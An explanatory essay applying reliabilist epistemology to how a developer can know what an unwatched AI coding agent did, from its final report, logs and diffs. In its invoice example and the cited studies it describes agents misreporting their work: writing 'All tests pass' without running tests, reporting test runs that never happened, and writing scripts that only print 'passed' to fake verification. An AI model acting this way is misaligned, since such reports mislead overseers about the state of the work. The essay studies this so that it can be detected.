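# When a human overseer knows what an AI agent did

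## What does an overseer have to go on after an AI agent has finished?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions in software, such as editing files or running commands. A coding agent works on computer programs. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a function that puts the wrong due dates on invoices. Forty minutes later, the developer comes back to a message from the agent. It describes a mistake in how the function handled the end of February, a correction, and a new test for leap years, and it ends "All tests pass." (A test is a small program that runs a piece of the code and compares the result with the right answer. A project may have thousands.) The developer believes the message and accepts the change.

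The developer in this example is the overseer, the person responsible for judging what the agent did and whether to accept it. The overseer now holds several beliefs about forty minutes of work that nobody watched. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and good grounds for belief, has several theories that bear on whether these beliefs amount to knowledge. According to one of them, reliabilism, the answer depends on how often beliefs formed in the same way turn out to be true.

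*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) calls this way of working ordinary and points out that research on trust in automation offers little guidance on it. That research dealt with displays, logs and explanations that a designer built for the operator, whereas a coding agent's message comes from the system whose behaviour it describes.

Agents can work unwatched for long stretches. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) describes a computer that wakes five times a day and starts a session of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. The agent works through eight of the developer's code repositories, fixes failing automated checks, builds features Holloran requested the night before, and opens pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into the main code. Holloran reviews and merges, and the next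 run starts from whatever changed. If Holloran has a mistaken belief about the work at one review, the next run builds on that mistake. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that agents picking up a job in a later session, like the developer, depend on a record of what happened before.

### The records and who writes them

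The agent's last message is its final report. The agent writes all of it, and may no longer have the whole job in its context. Claude Code, for example, can replace the earlier part of a long session with a summary, which the agent then works from.

The surrounding software logs the agent's actions and their results as the agent works. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code continuously saves the session to a file in which each line holds a message, an action or its result, or bookkeeping data. The user can export the session as readable text. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich base their research on the fact that the agent does not compose this record. The agent does, however, choose the commands, and sometimes it also writes the program that a command runs. If an agent writes and runs a script that only prints "12 passed", the log will accurately record that output even though the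 script tested nothing. For this reason, Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Information Needs in Code Review* that evidence drawn from a log should indicate whether each check came from the project's own tests or from a script the agent wrote.

Many models also write reasoning text to themselves before and between actions, but the overseer often cannot read it. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Thinking* explains that users see a summary written by a different model, that no setting returns the original, and that many models show nothing by default. So a developer who reads an agent's reasoning in Claude Code is reading another model's summary. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy. The company does not expose the raw text, but provides a summary on request.

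That makes the summariser a reviewing model, meaning an AI model that reads, judges or summarises another agent's log or report. The developer can also give a reviewing model the log of the invoice job and ask whether the tests passed. Products have begun to include this kind of help. Anthropic's release notes for April 2026 announce a one-line recap for users who return to a session, and a separate group of agents that looks for bugs in a proposed change. A separate reviewer like this has taken no part in the work, which may make it a more detached judge, but it has only the records and the files to go by.

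The last item on the list is the changed files. The agent wrote their new contents, and version-control software, which keeps successive versions of a project, works out the line-by-line difference between old and new (the "diff"). Unlike everything else on the list, the files are the work itself rather than an account of it. But they do not show anything that left them unchanged, such as a test run or an attempt that the agent reversed.

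Estes and colleagues note that a reviewer of a pull request usually sees the diff and the agent's own description. The log would also show what the agent read, ran and abandoned. Raw logs are often too long to read during a review, which makes summaries appealing, whichever model writes them.

### Actions, outcomes, omissions and reasons

A developer who asks what the agent did with the invoice function probably wants to know several things. One is whether the agent ran the tests, and whether it did so after its last edit. A log entry can show this. Another is whether the function now gives the right dates. The log helps with this only if some command checked them; otherwise, the developer has to try the function.

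Work left undone is harder to find. If the request also mentioned credit notes and the agent never got to them, the log will have no entry about them, and a reviewer will notice the gap only by comparing the log with the original request. Estes and colleagues propose that software should make this comparison and list the requirements the agent never acted on, along with any run that stopped because it hit a time or step limit.

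A log of commands and results can't confirm why an agent made a change. Suppose the agent also changed how the function rounds amounts. Its final report may give a reason, even a good one, but that reason is the agent's own explanation. Estes and colleagues want every such statement labelled as explanation, to keep it separate from what the log shows happened.

Two kinds of statement in a final report need separate names. An action claim is a statement that the agent did something, such as "I ran the tests." An outcome claim is a statement that a result holds, such as "All tests pass." Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw this distinction and explain why it matters for checking. A reader can match an action claim to the action in the log. To support an outcome claim, a reader has to find a different thing, the action that verified the outcome, and there may not have been one. (They also separate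 out claims of not having done something, such as "I did not modify the config." A log supports a claim like that by containing no action on the file in question. This is weaker support than it looks, since a single command can rewrite files that it does not name.)

"All tests pass" means that every test passes now. If an agent ran the whole suite, saw it pass, and then tidied one more file, it could truthfully write "I ran the tests" and "they passed", but "All tests pass" might be false. The statement could also be true while the invoices are wrong, if no test covers the faulty case.

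Yang and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent's claim about its action was true but its claim about the outcome was false. A user asked the agent to repair a database that was missing its tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist when the rest of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had added the code, as it reported, but the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to carry out.

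Their paper also separates the quality of the work from the accuracy of the report, since an agent can describe an unfinished job accurately or a successful one wrongly. It counts a claim as unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes further than they support. A claim of the second sort may still be true. If the agent in the invoice example never ran the tests, "All tests pass" might still be correct, and the developer's belief with it, but no test run would support either.

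### True belief, justified belief and knowledge

Philosophers distinguish knowledge from mere true belief. Suppose a person on a train wonders whether she locked her front door. She can't bear the thought that it is unlocked, so she decides she must have locked it, and in fact she did. Her belief is true, but she doesn't know that she locked the door, because her wish would have produced the same belief if she hadn't.

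Suppose instead that she distinctly remembers turning the key in a lock that has worked for ten years, but the bolt snapped that morning and the door is open. Her belief that the door is locked is false, but it is justified, because she has done nothing wrong in holding it and most people in her position would hold it too.

Or suppose that she turned the key, pushed the door, felt it hold, and remembers all this, and the door is locked. Then she knows that it is. (Turning the key stands to the locked door roughly as running a command stands to its outcome, which is why the push matters.)

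According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), philosophers in the 1960s generally agreed that knowing something requires at least that it is true, that one believes it, and that one is justified in believing it. Edmund Gettier had shown in 1963 that these conditions are not enough, since a justified belief can still be true by luck. But philosophers still considered justification necessary, so they had to explain what justifies a belief.

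### Reliability

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Alvin Goldman (1979) explained justification by what causes a belief. Beliefs that come from wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning or hasty generalisation strike us as unjustified, and these processes lead to error much of the time. The beliefs that strike us as justified come from processes such as perception, memory and good reasoning, and are mostly true. Goldman concluded that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process of forming beliefs, which is the simplest form of process reliabilism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the view with "if and only if", which makes reliability necessary as well as sufficient.

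The theory fits how we grade beliefs. In one of Goldman's examples, a man thinks he has seen a mountain goat. We take his belief more seriously if he had a good look from thirty yards than if he caught a glimpse from far away, and beliefs formed from distant glimpses are in fact wrong more often.

"Process" needs care, because it can mean two things. A process token is one particular episode of forming a belief, such as the developer's reading the report on the invoice function this afternoon and coming to believe that the tests pass. It yields one belief, true or false, and no percentage attaches to it. A process type is a general kind of episode, such as believing a final report that ends "All tests pass". Goldman's theory is about types, since only a type can yield truth 80% of the time. Reliability is then a ratio:

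reliability of a process type = true beliefs it produces ÷ all beliefs it produces

Suppose the developer read 50 final reports with that ending over the past year and believed them all, and all the tests had in fact passed in 45 cases. Believing such reports then has a reliability of 45/50, or 0.9. If the developer had instead formed each belief by looking up the last test run in the log, and had been right 49 times out of 50, that process would have a reliability of 0.98. On Goldman's view, a belief about the invoice job would be better justified if it came from the log than if it came from the report, even though the belief would be the same. The example assumes that these are the right types of process to measure. Every token belongs to many types with different ratios, and philosophers call the difficulty of saying which type counts the generality problem.

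Goldman thought that our ordinary idea of justification is too vague to determine how high the ratio must be. It does not have to be 1, so a justified belief can be false, like the one about the broken lock. Goldman also left open whether the ratio covers only what actually happens in the long run, or also what would happen in realistic circumstances that never arise. Goldman wrote that we normally assume the frequency we have observed would be about the same in both. That is a substantial assumption for a developer whose fifty reports all came from small repairs and who is about to hand over a much larger job.

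Goldman's theory does not require the developer to have kept a tally, which overseers seldom do. On his view, a person can have a justified belief without knowing that it is justified, much as people can remember a fact correctly after forgetting where they learned it. The theory also implies that feeling sure of a report is no sign that the belief is justified.

Goldman refined the simple statement for processes that start from other beliefs, since good reasoning from false premises cannot be expected to reach the truth. Such a process must be conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of its results are true when its starting beliefs are true, and those starting beliefs must themselves be justified. The developer starts from the belief that the report contains the words "All tests pass", which can be reliably formed by reading the report. Whether the developer is justified in concluding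 that the tests do pass then depends on how often those words are true when an agent writes them.

That frequency depends on the agent, and Goldman, with some hesitation, had confined the relevant process to what goes on inside the believer's head. Sanford Goldberg argued in 2010 that this is too narrow for beliefs we take from others. In one case, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an informant forms a belief in a way that falls just short of justification and passes it on. According to Goldberg, the listener does not know what she was told, even though she handles it faultlessly, because of the weakness in how the informant formed the belief. A coding agent can be an informant of this kind whether or not it believes anything. David Armstrong had already compared beliefs that amount to knowledge with the readings of a reliable thermometer, which has no beliefs. If Goldberg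 is right, a developer can read the final report with complete attention and still not know that the tests pass, because the agent too often reports that they pass when they don't.

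## Can an agent's report be true and the overseer still not know?

Suppose the agent that repaired the invoice function never ran the tests. It changed the code, wrote the new test for leap years, and ended its final report with "All tests pass." The repair happens to be sound, and every test would pass if someone ran it. The developer reads the report and correctly believes that the tests pass.

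Of the last 50 reports with this ending, 45 were true, so the belief is also justified on Goldman's theory if nine in ten is reliable enough. Yet most philosophers would deny that the developer knows the tests pass, because the case has the same structure as the ones Gettier published in 1963.

In one of Gettier's cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job they both applied for, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith gets the job instead, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realising it. He had good evidence for his conclusion, but that evidence was about Jones, and the conclusion is true because of facts about Smith. Similarly, the developer's evidence is that this agent usually runs the tests before it writes "All tests pass", but this time it didn't run them. The tests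 do pass because the repair is good, but the report would have ended the same way if the repair had been bad.

An early explanation of these cases was that the person reasons from a false belief. Smith believes that Jones will get the job, and the developer may believe that the agent ran the tests. But a developer in a hurry may accept the last line without having any view about the test run, and that developer doesn't seem to know either. Similarly, in Bertrand Russell's example, a man looks at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time, and he need not have any thoughts about how the clock works.

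### Safety and fake barns

Other philosophers consider what the person would have believed if things had gone differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two such conditions. Under Robert Nozick's sensitivity condition, a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. The developer fails this condition because the agent would have written the same line even if the test had failed. But sensitivity also rules out knowledge that we seem to have. If the testing program were broken so that it always printed "passed", most developers would still trust it, so by this condition they don't know that it isn't broken.

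Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have defended a different condition on knowledge, called safety. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have formed it in the same way and been wrong. If the agent could easily have got the end of February wrong, the developer could easily have read the same sentence and believed something false. The developer's belief is then unsafe, which explains why it isn't knowledge.

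But suppose the tests were already passing and the agent only corrected the spelling of a comment, which could not have made any of them fail. "All tests pass" is true in every nearby case, although the agent had no test result to report. Defenders of safety reply that the other beliefs the same method could easily have produced also count. Someone who guesses that 17 × 19 is 323 makes a guess that could not have been false, but they might as easily have guessed 321. Similarly, the developer might as easily have read the same last line in a report on a riskier job, where it could have been false.

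This answer depends on what counts as "the same way". Suppose the agent wrote "All tests pass" after each of fifty past jobs. In forty of them it had run every test after its last edit, and they all passed. In the other ten it had run none, and the tests would have passed in five. An overseer who believed the report every time would have been right in 45 of the 50 jobs, but in only five of the ten where the agent hadn't run the tests. Today's belief fits both descriptions, since the overseer believed the agent's report and the agent hadn't run the tests. Past frequencies are only a rough guide to what could easily have happened, but the same difficulty arises for possibilities. We have to choose a process type before we can call the belief safe or unsafe, so safety does not avoid the generality problem.

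Goldman's 1976 paper *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* contains his best-known example of lucky belief. Henry is driving through the countryside and sees a barn in good light. The barn happens to be real, but Henry doesn't know that the district is full of painted fronts that look just like barns from the road. Most readers agree that Henry doesn't know he is seeing a barn. A review of Sanford Goldberg's book *Anti-Individualism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that, unlike Gettier's characters, Henry believes there is a barn because there is one, and nothing has gone wrong in how the barn led to his belief.

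The invoice job becomes a fake-barn case if the agent did run the tests, saw them pass and reported it, but in one job out of five writes the same line without running anything, and the developer can't tell these reports apart. Whether the developer knows, this time, that the tests pass is harder to answer than in the original case. The reviewer notes that some philosophers now reject the usual verdict on Henry, and objects to Goldberg's applying that verdict directly to informants. An overseer doesn't need to settle the dispute, because they can use the log to distinguish the two cases. The log contains a test run after the last edit in the fake-barn case but not in the Gettier case, and a developer who finds that run has a much better basis for the same belief.

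### Inference from a report

A developer can take one step or two to get from a report to the belief that the tests pass. Goldman requires an inference to be conditionally reliable and to start from justified beliefs, and this requirement applies differently to the two routes.

The one-step developer reads in the report that all tests pass, concludes that they do, and is right in 45 cases out of 50.

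The two-step developer first concludes that the agent ran the tests after its last edit and saw them pass, and from this concludes that they do pass. The second step has no failures here, since the tests passed in all forty jobs in which the agent ran them. But the first step leads to the truth in only forty cases out of fifty. Suppose that a reliability of 0.9 is enough for justification and 0.8 is not. Then the developer who thinks about how the agent could have known has an unjustified belief, while the developer who just accepts the last line has a justified one.

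This odd result comes from the five reports that were true by luck, which count as successes for the one-step developer but not for the two-step developer. Durán, in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, accepts counting such reports as successes. On his account, an output that is accurate by sheer luck is not an error, and whether a faulty process produced it is largely irrelevant to the system's reliability. That seems reasonable for comparing systems over thousands of jobs, but for a developer who wants to know about today's tests, the lucky reports make the record look better than it is.

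### Defeaters

A defeater is something that takes away the justification a belief would otherwise have. It can count against the belief itself, as when a colleague runs the tests and two fail, or against the belief's source. For example, agents sometimes report tests they never ran. If the developer remembers that last week this agent reported a test run that wasn't in the log, the developer has less reason to believe that the tests pass today, even though the memory is not evidence that any of them fail.

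One more false report may not weaken the developer's trust in the agent much, since the record already includes five and a sixth would lower the ratio only slightly. Evidence that today's report belongs to a less reliable group matters more. If the tests take twenty minutes and the report arrived two minutes after the last edit, the agent can't have run them all, and the overall rate of nine in ten no longer applies to this report. This defeater can itself be defeated if it turns out that the agent had access to a faster machine, because the short interval is then no longer a reason for doubt.

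Goldman's 1979 paper allowed for defeaters by adding the condition that the person has no other reliable process available that, if also used, would have led them not to hold the belief. If "available" includes opening the log, the developer in the Gettier case was never justified, since a look at the log would have ended the belief. But Goldman had in mind processes such as recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies, not gathering new evidence. On this reading, last week's false report is a defeater even if the developer doesn't think of it, but the unopened log is not.

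That seems too lenient for someone whose job is to judge the work, since an overseer could keep a belief justified by deliberately not checking it. Durán's version may be stricter. He calls the grounds for taking a system to be reliable "reliability indicators", and a person may keep relying on one unless a better one is available that would lead them to give up the belief. If a log that the developer could open with one click counts as available, it replaces the record of past reports as the indicator, and the developer in the Gettier case has to stop believing that the tests pass.

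### Testimony or an instrument reading?

People get many of their beliefs from instruments such as clocks and fuel gauges, and many from what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony. An agent's report looks like testimony, but it comes from a machine.

Goldberg held that a weakness in how an informant came to a belief can prevent the listener from knowing. According to Gerken's *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, the underlying hypothesis is that the reliability of the hearer's belief depends partly on the cognitive processes that produced the testimony. But Goldberg meant this to apply to people, and in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief* he defends not extending it to a mere mechanism such as a clock.

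Whether the developer's belief is justified depends on whether the agent is like a speaker or like a clock, though the developer lacks knowledge in either case. If the agent is like a speaker, the process behind the belief includes how the agent came to write the line. Today it wrote the line without running the tests, and lines written that way are true half the time, so the belief is plausibly unjustified. If the agent is like a clock, the process starts when the developer reads the screen, where a report looks the same whether or not the agent ran anything. Such reports are true 45 times in 50, so the belief is justified but true by luck.

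Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machines cannot testify. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they hold that asserting something means committing oneself to defending it with reasons, and that only a being that others can hold responsible can do that. They borrow Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" when it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, but the parrot is working as a measuring instrument and hasn't told anyone anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They think a language model trained for correctness may produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, but they also require that those who deal with an asserter can sanction it, and they argue that such a model doesn't meet this requirement.

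The instrument view also has problems. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) reviews several accounts of how we know things from instruments. In Alan Millar's account, a gauge showing half a tank gives us knowledge because the amount of fuel causes the reading. This fits the invoice case well, since the agent's line resembles the reading of a gauge that nobody has connected to the tank. Freiman objects that such accounts examine the device and our senses but neglect the content of the sentences a machine produces. A fuel gauge measures one thing, and a driver can learn how far to trust it, but an agent's final report may contain thirty claims of different kinds. If the agent has reported accurately in the past on which files it edited, that is little evidence that it ran the tests when it reports doing so.

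Freiman proposes a third category, technology-based belief. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new categories of this kind help much. Bell assumes that present systems lack the intention to communicate that most accounts of testimony require, but recommends treating them as if they were human testifiers wherever the comparison helps to answer a question. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, looks instead at whether the person takes the output at face value. By that criterion, two developers can relate differently to the same report, "All tests pass." One may take the agent's word for it, while the other treats the report as a signal that has been right nine times out of ten.

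The disagreement matters most for an overseer who has no record to go on. Some philosophers think that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. According to Freiman, Sosa holds that we don't need a basis for trusting our senses but do need one for trusting an instrument, and that we build it up by using the instrument. Part of the case for trusting colleagues by default is that they have to answer to the rest of the team if, for example, they falsely say that the tests pass. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that nobody can sanction a model in the relevant sense, this part of the case doesn't apply to agents. Treating agents as instruments then seems the better policy at the start, even if Bell's comparison is useful for other purposes.

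Sparrow and Flenady also conclude that a machine's output can justify a belief only if some person vouches for it. When the developer merges the change and tells the team that the tests pass, the team relies on the developer. If a test turns out to fail, "the agent said so" may serve as an excuse, but the developer still has to answer for the claim.

### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) asked how anyone could vouch for a scientific computer simulation whose workings nobody can follow. Such a simulation can involve so many steps that no human could check them all. If justification required checking every step, scientists would never be justified in believing the results.

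Durán and Formanek's answer, computational reliabilism, adapts Goldman's theory. It holds that a belief about a simulation's results is justified if a reliable simulation led to it. Nobody has to inspect every step, because the grounds for thinking the simulation reliable can come from outside it. Durán and Formanek name four sources of these grounds: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. In *Beyond Transparency* (2026), Durán extends the theory to machine learning and adds the debates and repeated studies through which a community comes to accept or reject a system.

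For a coding agent, the indicators might look like this:

- **Verification** asks whether the software does what its designers specified. The designers might specify that "All tests pass" can appear in a report only when the surrounding software has recorded a full and successful run after the last edit. Someone would then check that this rule holds.
- **Validation** compares outputs with the world. A team could take two hundred finished jobs, run the tests independently, and count how many of the reports were right.
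- **Robustness** is about whether accuracy survives a change in conditions. The team could give the agent a job in which the tests will not start, and see whether the report admits it.
- **History** would cover how this agent, and others built like it, have done in the same kind of project, including any false reports. A new version of the model makes the older part of this history less relevant.
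- **Expert knowledge** would come from engineers who know how such agents tend to fail. Durán and Formanek consider it rather weak by itself, since an expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic.

A high accuracy score isn't enough to justify believing an agent's reports. Durán describes an image classifier that two computer scientists trained on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort people into criminals and non-criminals. Its accuracy was about 95%. Durán argues that this didn't justify believing its verdict on anyone, because it contained no account of what criminality is and relied only on facial features. Similarly, if a team counted a report as accurate whenever it agreed with the output of the agent's own checking script, an agent could get a perfect score by writing scripts that always print "passed" and reporting that result.

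Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the theory's ratio should be measured for the system and the person together, because both contribute to the belief. In their example, a robot's screen shows "door, 100%". A novice takes this to mean there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits is more careful. Similarly, an experienced developer may take "All tests pass" to mean that the existing tests found no fault, while a manager may take it to mean that customers will get correct invoices. Even if the agent's report is true every time, the manager will sometimes be wrong. So validation should also include asking the reports' readers what they came to believe.

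### Does the overseer need reasons?

On the simplest version of reliabilism, a source only has to be reliable, and the person relying on it needs no view about whether it is. Internalists object that what justifies a belief must be something the believer has access to, such as a reason. Their best-known example is Laurence BonJour's Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having this power. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. Simple reliabilism implies that his belief is justified, but BonJour thinks it isn't.

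A new employee who accepts a coding agent's report on the first day at work is in a position like Norman's. The agent is excellent and did run the tests, but the employee knows nothing about the agent or how often such reports are true. When a manager asks why the change went to customers, the employee can only answer that the agent reported that it was fine.

Schmidt and Blatt think that this is not enough for a responsible user. Nobody can judge a system's reliability from outside their own perspective, so users who will have to answer for the results need reasons to think the system is reliable. They need not produce all the reasons themselves. For non-experts, Schmidt and Blatt propose that independent certifiers examine both the system and how people use it. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, goes further and holds that only internalist justification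 produces knowledge. On this view, someone who cannot evaluate a claim directly must at least keep evaluating the reliability of its source.

Externalists, who deny that a believer needs access to what justifies a belief, can reply that this confuses having a justified belief with being able to show that one has it. Small children know a great deal from what adults tell them, but could not defend any of it. Requiring reasons also leads to a regress. If the employee needs a reason to trust the agent, that reason will come from another source, such as a certificate, and the employee will need a reason to trust that too. Durán and Formanek face this regress because they take a middle position. They don't ask users to justify the simulation step by step, but they do require anyone who relies on a method of checking it to give reasons for thinking that method reliable. They admit that they cannot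 say where the chain of reasons ends.

Goldman suggested that we judge a belief by comparing its source with mental lists of sources we have learned to approve or disapprove of. Clairvoyance resembles the sources we disapprove of, so we call Norman's belief unjustified even though the story stipulates that his power is reliable. This explains our reaction without assuming that Norman has a duty to have reasons. If Goldman is right, people's verdicts on the new employee will probably depend on what they already think of AI agents, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use those verdicts as evidence.

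Another case is harder for reliabilists. Suppose the company that supplies the agent replaces the model overnight with one that often skips the tests. The developer doesn't hear about the change, and the reports look the same as before. An internalist can say the developer's beliefs are as justified as they were yesterday, because the developer's reasons haven't changed. A simple reliabilist who counts the new model's reports separately has to say the beliefs lost their justification overnight, which sounds unfair to the developer. Some reliabilists answer that "reliable" can mean reliable in the believer's actual circumstances or in the circumstances we normally judge by, and that the beliefs are justified in the second sense. But if the new model's report is false, nobody would say the developer knows the tests pass, however good the developer's reasons were.

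The externalist seems to be right about knowledge, and the internalist seems to be right about what the overseer's job requires. The new employee may well know that the tests pass, since the agent ran them and reports such things reliably. But an overseer has to decide whether to accept the work and then answer for that decision, which takes reasons that other people can examine. One such reason is that the agent has never been wrong before, and another is a certificate from someone who tested it. The developer in the Gettier case also had a reason of this kind, a count of 45 true reports in 50, but it did not help. The developer had counted reports as true by checking whether the tests passed, without noting whether the agent had run them.

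## Why does a report's reliability depend on how it is classified?

The developer who counted 45 true reports in 50 had put every report ending "All tests pass" into one group. Counting only reports on large repairs might have given a different but equally correct figure, and on Goldman's theory the choice of group can decide whether the developer's belief is justified. This is the generality problem, which Goldman noticed in 1979. Richard Feldman pressed it as an objection in *Reliability and Justification* (1985), and Conee and Feldman gave the fullest statement of it in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998).

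### One belief, many processes

In Conee and Feldman's example, Smith has good eyesight and can tell common trees apart. On a sunny afternoon she looks out of a window, sees a nearby maple, and comes to believe there is a maple near the house. Her belief is clearly justified. A reliabilist wants to explain this by the reliability of the process that produced the belief, so we have to ask what that process was.

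In one sense, the process that produced Smith's belief was a series of events. Light from the tree reached her eyes, signals passed into her brain, and she formed the belief. But this series is a process token, meaning a single occurrence, and only a type of process can be reliable.

The process by which Smith formed her belief belongs to many types. She formed the belief by sight, by looking at the shape of a leaf, and from one very specific pattern of light on the retina. Since a window pane is solid, she also identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction. Beliefs formed by sight are fairly reliable in general, and judging that a maple is near from the look of a maple leaf is much more reliable. Identifying the species of trees behind solid obstructions is unreliable, because people usually can't see the trees. Every property of the episode puts it into a further type, so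 the list of types has no end.

Conee and Feldman call reliabilism "radically incomplete" until someone explains which type of process is the relevant one. Without that explanation, they argue, it yields no verdict about Smith. In their view, philosophers overlook this because they describe the process in one way, as "vision" for example, and take the verdict from that description.

### What a solution would have to do

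One of Conee and Feldman's three requirements is that the choice of type must follow from a general principle. They compare talk of "the relevant type" to a theory that the suitable type of horse wins races. The theory explains nothing if the theorist waits for each result and then says that some feature of the winner made it suitable. The principle may be vague, because our idea of justification is vague, but it has to cover every belief that is definitely justified or definitely not.

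The principle must also give believable results. A rule that grouped beliefs by the day of the week they were formed would be general, but it would implausibly make all beliefs formed on a Tuesday equally justified.

Finally, the principle must make the verdicts depend on reliability. Conee and Feldman imagine a theorist who recognises only two types of process, belief based on adequate evidence and belief based on inadequate evidence. This theorist would get plausible verdicts, but they would come from a prior idea of what makes evidence adequate. An overseer would do the same by sorting past reports into "those I had good reason to trust" and the rest, because the sorting requires already knowing what a good reason is.

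### Too narrow and too broad

Feldman described two ways a choice of process type can fail. Olsson's *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* (2016) illustrates both with Jones, who comes to believe he has won the lottery by reading the local newspaper. If we describe the process so narrowly that it happens only once, its reliability is 1 if Jones won and 0 if he didn't. Feldman calls this the single case problem. It means a belief is justified exactly when it is true, so nobody could have a justified belief that was false.

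If we describe the process as "reading", we have to give Jones's belief the same grade as whatever people come to believe from horoscopes and advertisements. This is the no-distinction problem. Conee and Feldman's example is a belief formed by a quick glance, which is enough to see that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has.

Narrowing the type can raise a method's reliability without making the method any better, even before the type is reduced to a single case. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, shows this with Lyons's example of someone who adds two numbers when asked to multiply them. With positive whole numbers, adding gives the right answer only for 2 × 2. The method is therefore right once in 100 over all pairs of numbers from 1 to 10, once in nine over pairs from 1 to 3, and every time if we count only the case of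 2 and 2.

A narrow type can also fail to distinguish knowledge from superstition. In another of Conee and Feldman's cases, Smith recognises an elm by the tiny notches around its leaf. Jones counts the notches, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because he believes nine is the magic number for elms. Suppose that only elms have leaves with this look. If we count only episodes that match Jones's in every causal detail, from the leaf's exact look to the final belief, every one ends in a true belief. Under this classification, Jones's numerology is as reliable as Smith's expertise.

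Broad types have caused problems in practice. Buijsman cites a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru of software that classified faces by gender. The software was about 99% accurate for white men and 65.3% accurate for the group it did worst on. A member of that group would have learned very little about the reliability of their own result from a single accuracy figure for everyone.

### A thousand reports

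In this invented example, a team kept 1,000 final reports in which its coding agent wrote "All tests pass". After each job, someone independently ran the tests to check the report. In 900 cases the log contained a full test run after the last edit, and 891 of those reports were true. The other 9 were false because a few tests pass on one run and fail on the next. In the remaining 100 cases the log contained no such run, but 70 reports were true anyway because the work was sound. The team then grouped these 100 reports by the size of the change, counting a change as small if it affected 50 lines or fewer.

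| Past reports counted | Number | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 1,000 | 961 | 96.1% |
| Test run in the log | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| No test run in the log | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| No test run, small change | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| No test run, large change | 60 | 32 | 53% |

All five percentages are correct and consistent with each other. The overall rate is the average of the rates with and without a test run, weighted by the share of reports in each group: 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 70% = 96.1%.

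Tonight the agent changes 60 lines of the invoice code, runs no tests, and ends its report with the usual sentence. The developer believes it without opening the log. Suppose that 90% reliability is enough for justification. The developer's belief is justified if we count all past reports, which are 96.1% reliable. It is unjustified if we count only reports without a test run, which are 70% reliable, or only reports of large changes without a test run, which are 53% reliable.

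More detail can also raise the figure. If tonight's change had been 30 lines long, the same three steps would have given 96.1%, 70% and 95%. The belief would have gone from justified to unjustified and back as the description became more exact, even though the belief and the report stayed the same.

Goldman restricts the process to what goes on inside the believer's head, but he later acknowledged, in a passage Olsson quotes, that this gives no criterion for picking out a single type. The restriction seems to support choosing 96.1%, since the developer's thinking was the same tonight as on any other night and the missing test run did not affect it. But the same mental episode was also a case of reading a message late in the evening, of believing a claim about invoices, and of accepting a three-word sentence, and each of these types has its own rate.

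If we follow Goldberg and include the source of the report in the process, we have even more types to choose from. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, points out that we can describe a system built on a language model by its training, its tools, the prompt it received, or the way an organisation uses its output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Matthew Frise's argument that a process's reliability can also change over time, as weather forecasting is more reliable now than it was twenty years ago. If the team's 1,000 reports came from several versions of the agent, someone has to decide how many of the older ones still count toward its reliability.

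### The reference class problem

Insurers face the same choice. Suppose a company wants the probability that a fifty-year-old customer who smokes and runs marathons will die within a year. It can look up the death rate for fifty-year-olds, for smokers or for marathon runners, and will get three different answers. It might prefer the rate for people who fit all three descriptions, but it may have only two such customers. The set of cases used to calculate a frequency is called a reference class, and the difficulty of choosing one is the reference class problem.

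Hájek (2007) explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the reference class problem arises when we can classify something in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. Philosophers have usually seen this as a defect, often a fatal one, in frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class of cases. Hájek argues that versions of the rival views have the same problem. On one rival view, for example, a probability is a propensity, the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result. But tonight's set-up can be described as the agent working on a program or as the agent making a large change without testing it, and these may have different tendencies. Some versions of the rival views avoid the problem, but Hájek thinks they don't make clear why probability should guide our reasoning and decisions.

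Reliability in Goldman's sense is how often a type of process produces true beliefs, so choosing a process type also means choosing a reference class. The two problems differ in which facts we can use. When we estimate the probability that tonight's tests pass, we can use any relevant fact, including the size of the change. A reliabilist can use the size only if it is part of the process that led to the developer's belief, and it isn't obvious that it is, since the developer never looked at it.

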